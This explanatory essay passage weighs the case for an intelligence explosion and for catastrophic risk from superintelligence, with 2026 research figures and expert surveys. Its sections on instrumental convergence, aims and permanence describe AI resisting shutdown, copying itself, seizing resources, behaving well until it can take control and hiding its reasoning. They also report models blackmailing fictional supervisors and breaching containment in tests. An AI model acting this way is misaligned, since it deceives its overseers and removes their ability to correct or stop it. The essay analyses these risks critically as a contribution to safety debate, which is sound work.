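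Daly makes a similar charge about optimism. He thinks Zuckerberg uses "confident inevitability" to keep shareholders patient with enormous bets, as he did with the metaverse, Meta's earlier project for virtual worlds. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, goes further and says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming. She thinks the danger is the people who control the technology. Whether superintelligence is coming depends on how AI systems improve, and the sellers' motives are poor evidence about that.

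## How machines could come to exceed human intelligence

Human ability is not an obvious stopping point for AI. Chess programs kept improving after they beat the best human players. Learning from human writing need not limit language models to the human level, because developers also train them on problems with checkable answers, and a correct answer can be one that no person has found.

An AI that only matched a good human researcher would still have advantages that no person has. Developers could run many copies of it at once, make it run faster, or give it more hardware, while a human brain can't be enlarged. Dong (董) writes in a Chinese news report, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, that a top researcher needs years of study, while a model upgrade can give every copy the same new ability at once.

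Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) argues that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. That might amount to a collective superintelligence even if no single copy of the AI were cleverer than a person. But a million copies of one model would probably share the same blind spots, so they would contribute less than a million researchers who think differently. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

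### The argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Its successors could then design even better ones, and the result would be an intelligence explosion.

If people can design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine should be able to design an even better one, starting a cycle of improvement. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But the cycle could repeat forever and still slow down, if each improvement is smaller or takes longer than the one before.

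The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument more carefully in "The Singularity" (2010). He used AI for a machine at the human level, AI+ for one above it and AI++ for one far above it:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

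Defeaters are things that stop capable systems from building better ones, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers cites one comparison, between Alan Turing and an average person. Chalmers says a modest difference in design ability separated inventing the computer from inventing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It's also unclear whether the difference was modest, or whether Turing's machines could design anything.

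Even if the thesis is true, it does not guarantee a fast explosion. If each generation of AI were 10 percent better than the last, a thousandfold improvement would take 73 generations, or more than 36 years at six months each.

### A simple growth model

Economists and AI researchers often describe the feedback with one equation:

dA/dt = k · A^s

A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent s is the strength of the feedback. When capability rises by 1 percent, the speed of improvement rises by about s percent.

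The time needed to double capability from level A is proportional to A^(1−s), so each doubling takes 2^(1−s) times as long as the one before. This factor is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, if s is 1.2, and 2^(0.2), or about 1.15, if s is 0.8. These small differences compound over ten doublings, which multiply capability by about a thousand. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

| s | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
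|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

When s is 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years, so the equation gives infinite capability at the end of that time. Nobody expects that of a real machine, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives one reason why it would: the equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. In an example from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds, and each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so the total never passes four years. Reaching infinity in a finite time requires the time per generation to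 shrink toward zero. If it stops shrinking at a month or a day, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it never reaches infinity.

### What s stands for, and why nobody knows it

In one common version of the model, AI does all the research, computing power is fixed, and A measures how efficiently the AI workers use it. Then s = 1 + λ − β. Here λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers help, given that people or machines working side by side partly duplicate one another's efforts, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, s is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If the values are swapped, s is 0.8 and progress slows.

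Nobody can look up these values, because no AI system has yet done all the research, and past data mostly record what people achieved. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess programs to show that the value of s also depends on how one measures capability. The programs' Elo ratings, the standard chess scores, have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of winning have risen exponentially. Fitting the equation to the Elo ratings gives an s of 0, while fitting it to the odds gives an s of 1. General intelligence has no agreed scale that would settle which value is right.

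Finally, s may change along the way. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of low-level code that runs at 50 percent of the highest possible efficiency. AI might improve it very quickly, but could at most double its efficiency. They expect "growth spurts" that end when the parts AI is good at improving no longer hold back the rest.

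### AI doing AI research in 2026

Recursive self-improvement has started in the loose sense that AI systems help to build their successors. Some writers apply the term to any such feedback, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people, according to a 2026 note for the AI testing organization METR.

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Anthropic said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to make these ratings. The share of work automated also doesn't directly measure how much faster research progresses. If the remaining 74 percent takes as long as before and people have to do it in sequence, automating 26 percent speeds up the whole by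 a factor of at most 1.35.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its post "Research acceleration" defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention. Such an intern would speed up research a good deal but not fully automate it, because people still choose what to work on.

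Other figures support the same conclusion, and most also come from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. AI systems generally do better on optimization problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but the systems often fail at complex debugging.

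The leading companies also give different explanations for the recent speed-up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, primarily because AI is getting better at building AI. An OpenAI essay on perplexity attributes the steep improvement in the company's models in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. Both explanations may be right for their own companies, and OpenAI's covers only how well models predict text. Still, OpenAI's account is a good reason not to assume that every acceleration comes from AI improving itself.

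### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this with numbers. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their calculation, it happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort;
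- the increase in research effort that results from more capable AI;
- the increase in AI capability that results from better algorithms.

They estimate the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The second would then have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

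The paper estimates the real figure by comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when AI coding help had no clearly established benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching 15 percent per point over the same period would have taken roughly a ninefold gain. The paper therefore concludes that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they appear to be strengthening.

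The September paper is more optimistic about the return to research. Dong reports that it cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If AI research became fully automated and returns stayed in that range, progress could be ten times faster than today in about a year and a half.

If the return is 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold calculated by Cunningham and colleagues falls from 15 percent to about 8 percent. That is slightly below their 9 percent estimate, so the acceleration would already be self-sustaining. But their estimate assumes a fourfold gain, which they think is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would give only about 4 percent per point. The comparison is also rough because the two papers may measure research effort differently.

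The evidence so far suggests that the feedback is real but not yet self-sustaining. The economists find their result reassuring but very uncertain. They have almost no direct evidence for the second quantity, and two of them say in the METR note that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

### Objections and replies

Thorstad thinks the strong claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people needs much better evidence than anyone has offered. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Rapid growth often levels off. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

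**Ideas get harder to find.** A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject rather than the researcher.

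Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, accept that returns diminish but think the feedback could still outweigh this. They find that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, better software adds AI researchers faster than the problems get harder. But they estimate effort from the number of human researchers, and computing power for experiments also grew quickly, so some of the progress may have come from the added computing power.

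**Computing power and experiments could limit how fast AI improves.** If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and leave the last tenth alone, the whole becomes only ten times faster. In AI research, experiments may be the part that stays slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A million AIs doing research would need chips for their experiments as well as to run themselves. Many improvements to algorithms also seem to help mainly in very large training runs, so better ideas may not be enough without more computing power.

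If better judgment lets AI researchers learn more from each experiment, a shortage of chips would matter less. An attempt to estimate how far research labor can replace experiments was inconclusive. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in which AI improves only software from loops in which it could also improve chip designs or chip production. The hardware loops would start more slowly because factories and power stations take a long time to build.

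Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate several of these loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce infinite growth within six years. Modest automation elsewhere could therefore make a large difference. The simulation assumes that AI already does all the software research, which is the hardest step to predict, so the result is not a forecast.

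The September paper acknowledges that hardware limits, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report.

**More computing power has brought only steady gains.** Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power produced at best linear improvement. For chess and Go, that result depends on measuring skill with Elo ratings, which make exponential gains in winning odds look linear. The other three areas do not have that problem, so the survey still partly supports the objection that more computing power brings only steady gains.

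**AI might not want to improve itself.** Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI capable of building a stronger successor would worry, as people do, that it might be unable to make the successor share its goals. This is a good reason to doubt that every advanced AI would try to improve itself, but it offers little protection when a company tells its AI to do the research and the AI complies.

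Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to going "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. That could be enough for superintelligence, which requires machines to do much better than people but not to be a million times more intelligent. Ordinary research led by people might also produce superintelligence, but more slowly and without an intelligence explosion.

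### How far away is it?

Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. Hinton's is about the event closest to superintelligence. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted him as expecting AI to close the gap with Albert Einstein, though "maybe not in the next few years". *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, a Korean news report (Jeong [정], 2026), gives a much nearer date from the September paper, but for a narrower achievement.

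| Forecaster | Made in | What counts as arrival | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed for METR | August 2025 | Growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) becomes three times as fast | 20% by 2029 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| People with strong forecasting records, same survey | August 2025 | The same | 8% by 2029 | Cunningham and colleagues |
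| Jack Clark | May 2026 | An AI that could build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| The September paper | September 2026 | AI does most of the AI research projects that now take people months | Possible within two years | Jeong |
| OpenAI's perplexity essay | 2026 | A burst of fundamental advances in how models learn from text | Conceivable from 2027 | OpenAI |
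| Hinton | June 2026 | AI closes the gap with Einstein | Within about 20 years | Fortune |

Clark and several of the September paper's authors work for AI companies, so their forecasts are not independent, but they know more than outsiders about what the systems can do. The METR survey is more independent, but it predates nearly all the evidence from 2026, so it may be too cautious.

An AI that could build its own successor might still be poor at law, medicine or running an organization. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to come first in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. Clark's event could therefore happen in 2028 and Hinton's not until the 2040s. The gap might also be very short if a system built to improve algorithms found a way for AI to learn unfamiliar work from a few examples.

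## The argument that superintelligence is a separate kind of risk

A machine that could pick up unfamiliar work from a few examples would be extremely useful. Many AI researchers think it could also be dangerous in a way that no earlier technology has been. Their argument does not require the machine to be conscious or malicious. It does not require an intelligence explosion either, although a sudden one would leave people less time to respond. In outline:

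1. People may build superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence would have great power to bring about whatever it aims at.
3. Its aims may differ from those of its developers and of people in general.
4. People could not reliably correct it.
5. The resulting failure could be permanent.
6. Therefore building superintelligence carries a risk of permanent catastrophe.

An AI has an "aim" in this sense if it keeps steering events toward a particular result and changes its methods when something gets in the way, whether or not anything inside it resembles human desire. *The Problem*, a statement of the case by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which drops any tactic that stops working but still chooses every move to win the game.

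*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the permanent disempowerment of people who survive as a permanent catastrophe, along with extinction. To meet this definition, people must have lost the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and must have no realistic way of regaining it. Handing work over to AI does not qualify as long as people can still take it back.

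Because every premise has to hold, the conclusion can be no more probable than the least probable premise. If each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe would be about 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be about 3 percent. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon, which requires an average of about 98 percent per premise. These calculations are only illustrations, since anyone can make the result look smaller by dividing the argument into more premises. But they show how people who disagree moderately about each premise can disagree greatly about the conclusion.

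### How it differs from other dangers

A misaligned superintelligence would differ from misuse, ordinary accidents and job loss because the AI itself could foresee the remedy and act against it. In cases of misuse, a person has the harmful aim and the AI is a tool, so the remedy is to stop or deter that person. In an ordinary accident, nothing is working toward the harm. A self-driving car that misreads a road sign does nothing to prevent engineers from fixing the fault. Job loss could hurt millions of people, but they could still vote for benefits, taxes or limits on automation.

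The categories overlap. A criminal might release a system that then pursues aims nobody gave it. People who lose their jobs to AI might also lose the bargaining power that makes governments listen to them, which is one slow route to disempowerment.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever signed, calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The comparison is about scale. A nuclear warhead has no aims of its own, so people decide whether to launch it, and other people can deter them, bargain with them or inspect their stockpiles. A pathogen is a closer comparison, because it spreads without anyone's help and can evolve resistance to a drug. But evolution has no foresight, so a virus cannot work out which laboratory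 is developing the vaccine or choose to stay undetected until it has infected enough people.

MIRI argues from this difference that winning the race to superintelligence would not benefit a country. A country can normally use a powerful weapon to gain an advantage, but it could not direct a misaligned superintelligence. This argument depends on the premise about correction, however. If the builders could control the machine, it might be the most valuable strategic asset in history, and governments would have a strong reason to race for it.

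Nuclear weapons and pathogens also differ from superintelligence in that they exist and people have seen what they do. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments", in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Nobody can safely build a misaligned superintelligence to see what happens, but parts of the argument make predictions about weaker systems. If increasingly capable agents always accepted correction and never took access they hadn't been given, that would be evidence against the argument. But TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reports that frontier models have in some cases breached containment during tests and hacked into real companies.

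### Can a very intelligent machine have any goal?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a machine could be highly intelligent without being wise or kind. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence were one axis of a graph and final goals the other, nearly every point would describe a possible agent. One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

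The thesis is easier to defend than it sounds, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Someone who is good at planning can use that skill to pursue any goal. He allows for minor exceptions, since a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a clever agent whose goal was to become stupid might not stay clever for long.

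Some philosophers think that anybody who fully understood morality would be moved to act on it, in which case a superintelligence might become good simply by learning enough. Bostrom replies that, even if there are moral facts, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to grasp them, or have another lasting desire strong enough to override any moral belief. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be very skilled at planning to satisfy it.

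In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist both in theory, like the idealized agent AIXI, and as physical machines.

Neither version gives any probabilities. The orthogonality thesis shows that a superintelligence need not be benevolent, but it is just as consistent with a benevolent one. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to build into a real machine.

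### Why different goals lead to the same means

If a machine could have almost any final goal, its behavior might seem impossible to predict. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* says otherwise. Some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five:

- Self-preservation. An agent that still exists next year can do more next year to achieve its goal, even if it places no value on its own existence.
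- Keeping its present final goals. If somebody changed them, the agent would stop working toward them.
- Becoming more intelligent, since better decisions usually bring better results.
- Better technology, which turns the same materials into more of whatever the agent is after.
- More resources, because almost any project can use additional energy, matter or computing power.

Omohundro (2008) had made a similar argument four years earlier, beginning with a robot that plays chess. He wrote that the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers take special precautions. He called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge, and people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having an urge to do it.

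The thesis has exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. It might also gain little from seeking more resources if the technology for doing so itself required many resources, or if equally powerful rivals had already taken them. Bostrom concedes that nobody fully understands how these considerations would apply to several superintelligences. His case is strongest for a single superintelligence without rivals.

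An AI with a modest goal could still be dangerous. If its goal were to make 32 paperclips, it could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check its count, because each check would make success very slightly more certain. This assumes that checking doesn't conflict with anything else in the AI's goal. If the goal also included saving energy or finishing early, the AI would have a reason to stop.

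MIRI argues that these intermediate aims could easily be fatal to people, even if the superintelligence didn't hate them. It might use the land, energy and even air that people need. It might remove people as a threat, since they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. Or it might build so much machinery, so fast, that the waste heat made Earth uninhabitable.

Some economists' reasoning suggests instead that a superintelligence might find it worthwhile to keep people around. Under the principle of comparative advantage, even somebody who is better at everything can gain from trading with somebody who is worse. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party would gain more by taking than by trading. People, for example, did not keep "trading" with horses after they had cars. The reply is sound, but it depends on the earlier premise about power, that a superintelligence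 could easily take what it wanted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the case to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares told Scripps News that he meant "literally everyone on the planet dying" and considered it the most likely outcome.

### Why developers might get the aims wrong

MIRI argues separately that developers will instill the wrong goals, since the danger of such goals does not establish this. Developers would first have to choose a goal that remained safe when an extremely capable system pursued it (*outer alignment*), then get that goal into the system (*inner alignment*). MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem. Training rewards behavior that developers can observe and score, but different internal goals can produce the same behavior.

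Human evolution is the usual illustration. Natural selection favored whatever led people to leave more descendants, and one result was a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to nutritious food for most of history, but it stopped doing so once they could manufacture sweets. MIRI expects AI training to produce similar substitute goals, which match the intended goal at first but diverge from it when the system becomes more capable or its circumstances change.

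This analogy shows that such a failure can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it will. MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. Developers can also choose examples for a purpose, test the result and retrain it, none of which evolution could do. MIRI still thinks the problem might occupy several generations of researchers.

### Replies about aims

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks people overstate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover and considers centralized control of AI a bigger danger, TVW reports. He has long argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that people have this wish because they evolved as social animals. Bostrom would agree on this point. He warns against attributing human motives to machines, and quotes Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazine covers that showed giant insect-like aliens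 carrying off women in torn dresses, as though aliens would find human women attractive.

But an AI with no wish to dominate could still take control of something because doing so helps it reach another goal, just as a chess program captures a queen to help it win. LeCun's reply removes one reason to expect machines to seek power, but not this instrumental one. His reply works better for AI with short, limited tasks, because a system that only has to answer the next question gains little from staying switched on. MIRI expects developers to move away from such systems because customers will pay for AI that completes long projects despite obstacles.

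Another reply is that language models are not random samples from all possible minds. People wrote the text and gave the ratings that shape them, so the models may absorb human values along with human knowledge. This is a difficulty for the older arguments. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI with a goal like counting sand than one with humanlike values. That now looks doubtful for language models, because ordinary training produces models that discuss fairness and kindness in human terms, while making one that cared only about counting sand would take deliberate effort.

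MIRI answers that an AI can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes, just as a scholar can predict what the followers of a religion will say without sharing their faith. It compares training an AI to teaching a tiger not to eat its keeper. The tiger learns which actions get it whipped, but it doesn't care about the keeper's life. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of ambition, deceit and revenge. TVW mentions reports that models in controlled simulations tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. Those scenes were artificial, so they don't show how models usually behave, but they suggest that models pick up people's bad qualities as well as their good ones.

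On balance, learning from human writing makes wholly alien goals less likely, but it is less clear whether the values a model picks up this way will last. Developers increasingly train models on problems with checkable answers, where the reward depends on the result and may not depend on how the model reached it. This training could erode those values.

Amodei accepts that developers could lose control of a model but thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He says the outcome depends on how carefully developers train the model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be one of the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly.

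Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the Substack newsletter thezvi, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts without explanation that developers can also build much more capable AI safely. The objection seems fair. Looking inside a model is still difficult, and MIRI quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, who said in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work". Using AI as a defense also works only if the defending AI is aligned. But MIRI also has to support its own claim that the odds of aligning a superintelligence within a decade are "extraordinarily low", and much of its support consists of analogies with evolution and tigers. The evidence doesn't justify either estimate, "very small" or "over 90 percent".

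### Why a failure might be permanent

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Air travel became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers then changed their designs. AI developers rely on this process even more, since they find most of a model's faults by testing it. But trial and error only works if people can try again, and they couldn't if the first serious failure of a superintelligence killed everyone or left people with no way to stop or change it.

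MIRI says developers would therefore have to solve many problems "on the first critical try". It argues that until a system is able to take control, developers can't test how it would behave with that option. Once it is able to, any failure might leave them no chance to try again. A misaligned system that could plan would have a reason to behave well until it could take control, so good behavior in tests would be poor evidence of good aims. MIRI compares this to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse high office. Training a model not to display dangerous reasoning might make matters worse by teaching it to hide that reasoning.

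*Why ASI Alignment Is Hard* lists three ways an error could arise before that point. People cannot specify exactly what they want a superintelligence to be, build exactly what they specify, or know exactly what they have built.

Critics reply that AI gains capability in steps, so the first AI that attempts something seriously harmful will probably not be capable enough to succeed, and people will learn from the attempt. The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern, because companies discovered them and paused some of their work. A commenter on *The Problem*, in the version posted to the online forum LessWrong, complained that MIRI's case depends on very fast progress. The commenter wrote that if people had three years to work with near-human AGI before it became obviously superintelligent, the chance of a takeover would be "way more complicated" to analyze.

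The permanence premise therefore depends heavily on the speed of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback in AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, which makes gradual progress more plausible. Gradual progress would give developers more chances to learn, but they would have to pause long enough to apply the lessons, and the lessons would have to carry over to the next system.

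MIRI doubts that they will carry over, because it thinks many of the hardest problems do not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. Early models that try to deceive their evaluators do it badly, which may persuade observers that there is nothing to worry about. However small the steps are, some system will be the first that could take control if it tried. Smaller steps make that system more like the last one developers tested, so the tests become more informative, but its first opportunity to take control will still be a real one.

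Gradual change could also become permanent. MIRI expects the economy to become more dependent on AI, so that shutting AI down would do more economic damage each year. People might learn from every failure and still, through many reasonable decisions, give up the institutions they would need to reverse course. The loss would be permanent only if no realistic way back remained, which is a demanding condition. Human populations have often recovered from conquest and dictatorship. But dictators die and their supporters fall out with each other, and an AI system might not have either weakness.

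### What experts estimate

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest of four large surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. Katja Grace leads the project, which has asked each time about outcomes as bad as human extinction.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Outcome in the question | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Long-run effects "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
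| 2022 | 738 | The same | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Several wordings | 5%, but 10% on one wording |
| 2024 | 1,580 | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 10% |

In 2016 the researchers assigned probabilities to five kinds of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported medians of 20 percent for an extremely good outcome and 25 percent for one that was good on balance, so a typical respondent was more hopeful than afraid. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported the same median for an extremely bad outcome as in 2016.

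AI Impacts carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio, has the fullest account. On the general question, the mean was 18.3 percent, well above the median of 10 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. When AI Impacts combined 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

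The question behind the 10 percent figure covered both human extinction and permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and respondents were not asked to assume that development would continue. Aaron Scher of MIRI misquoted the figure on TVW as the chance "that this technology kills us all if we keep building it".

Individual researchers have given much higher estimates, though for different events. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports an estimate from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

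| Who | Chance of human extinction | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Next decade | None stated |
| Irving | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
| Williams (reported) | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| MIRI's research leaders | Over 90% | None stated | No aggressive policy response soon |

Others avoid numbers. Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The same person can also give different figures. MIRI quotes Hinton as calling a 10 percent chance over 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments, and as saying elsewhere that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50 percent.

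There are no past cases from which to calculate any of these probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) acknowledges that the survey respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for the latest survey replied. That survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample.

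Wording also has a large effect. Respondents in the latest survey gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but for the automation of every occupation the date was 2098. The two events are nearly the same, and AI Impacts does not know why the dates are 56 years apart. If forecasts of automation are that sensitive to phrasing, a change in the extinction estimate from 5 to 10 percent may not mean much.

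Experts also differ in how well they know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. That might be a reason to give more weight to AI safety specialists. But people who already worry about extinction are more likely to become specialists, so specialists' higher estimates may partly reflect who chooses the field.

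Researchers' concerns spread out when they consider nearer dates and a longer list of dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three areas of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5 percent. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. In that poll, 30.4 percent considered it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet 48.5 percent expected AI's long-term effects to be fairly or very good. Someone can expect a good outcome and still see a serious chance of a terrible one.

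*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 models the AI Impacts question. Their answers are not an independent check on human estimates, because the models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about those estimates.

The surveys show that concern about extinction extends well beyond a few activists and company insiders, but they do not show a consensus. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of respondents to the latest survey put the risk at 1 percent or less and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". One of his readers adds that some optimists probably assume governments will restrict the technology. A researcher who expects strict regulation and puts the risk at 5 percent may therefore agree about the technology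 itself with one who expects no regulation and puts the risk at 50 percent.

The disagreement matters much more for deciding how many of AI's benefits to delay or give up to reduce the risk than for deciding whether to take the risk seriously. With 8.3 billion people alive, even a 1 percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 83 million lives.

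## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

An adult gorilla is much stronger than a person, but whether gorillas survive now depends mainly on people, who clear their forests, hunt them and pay the rangers who protect them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the *gorilla problem* in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. About ten million years ago, the gorillas' ancestors happened to give rise to the human line. People who build machines more intelligent than themselves might end up in the gorillas' position. Bostrom makes the same comparison in *Superintelligence*, but adds that people have the one advantage of making the first move.

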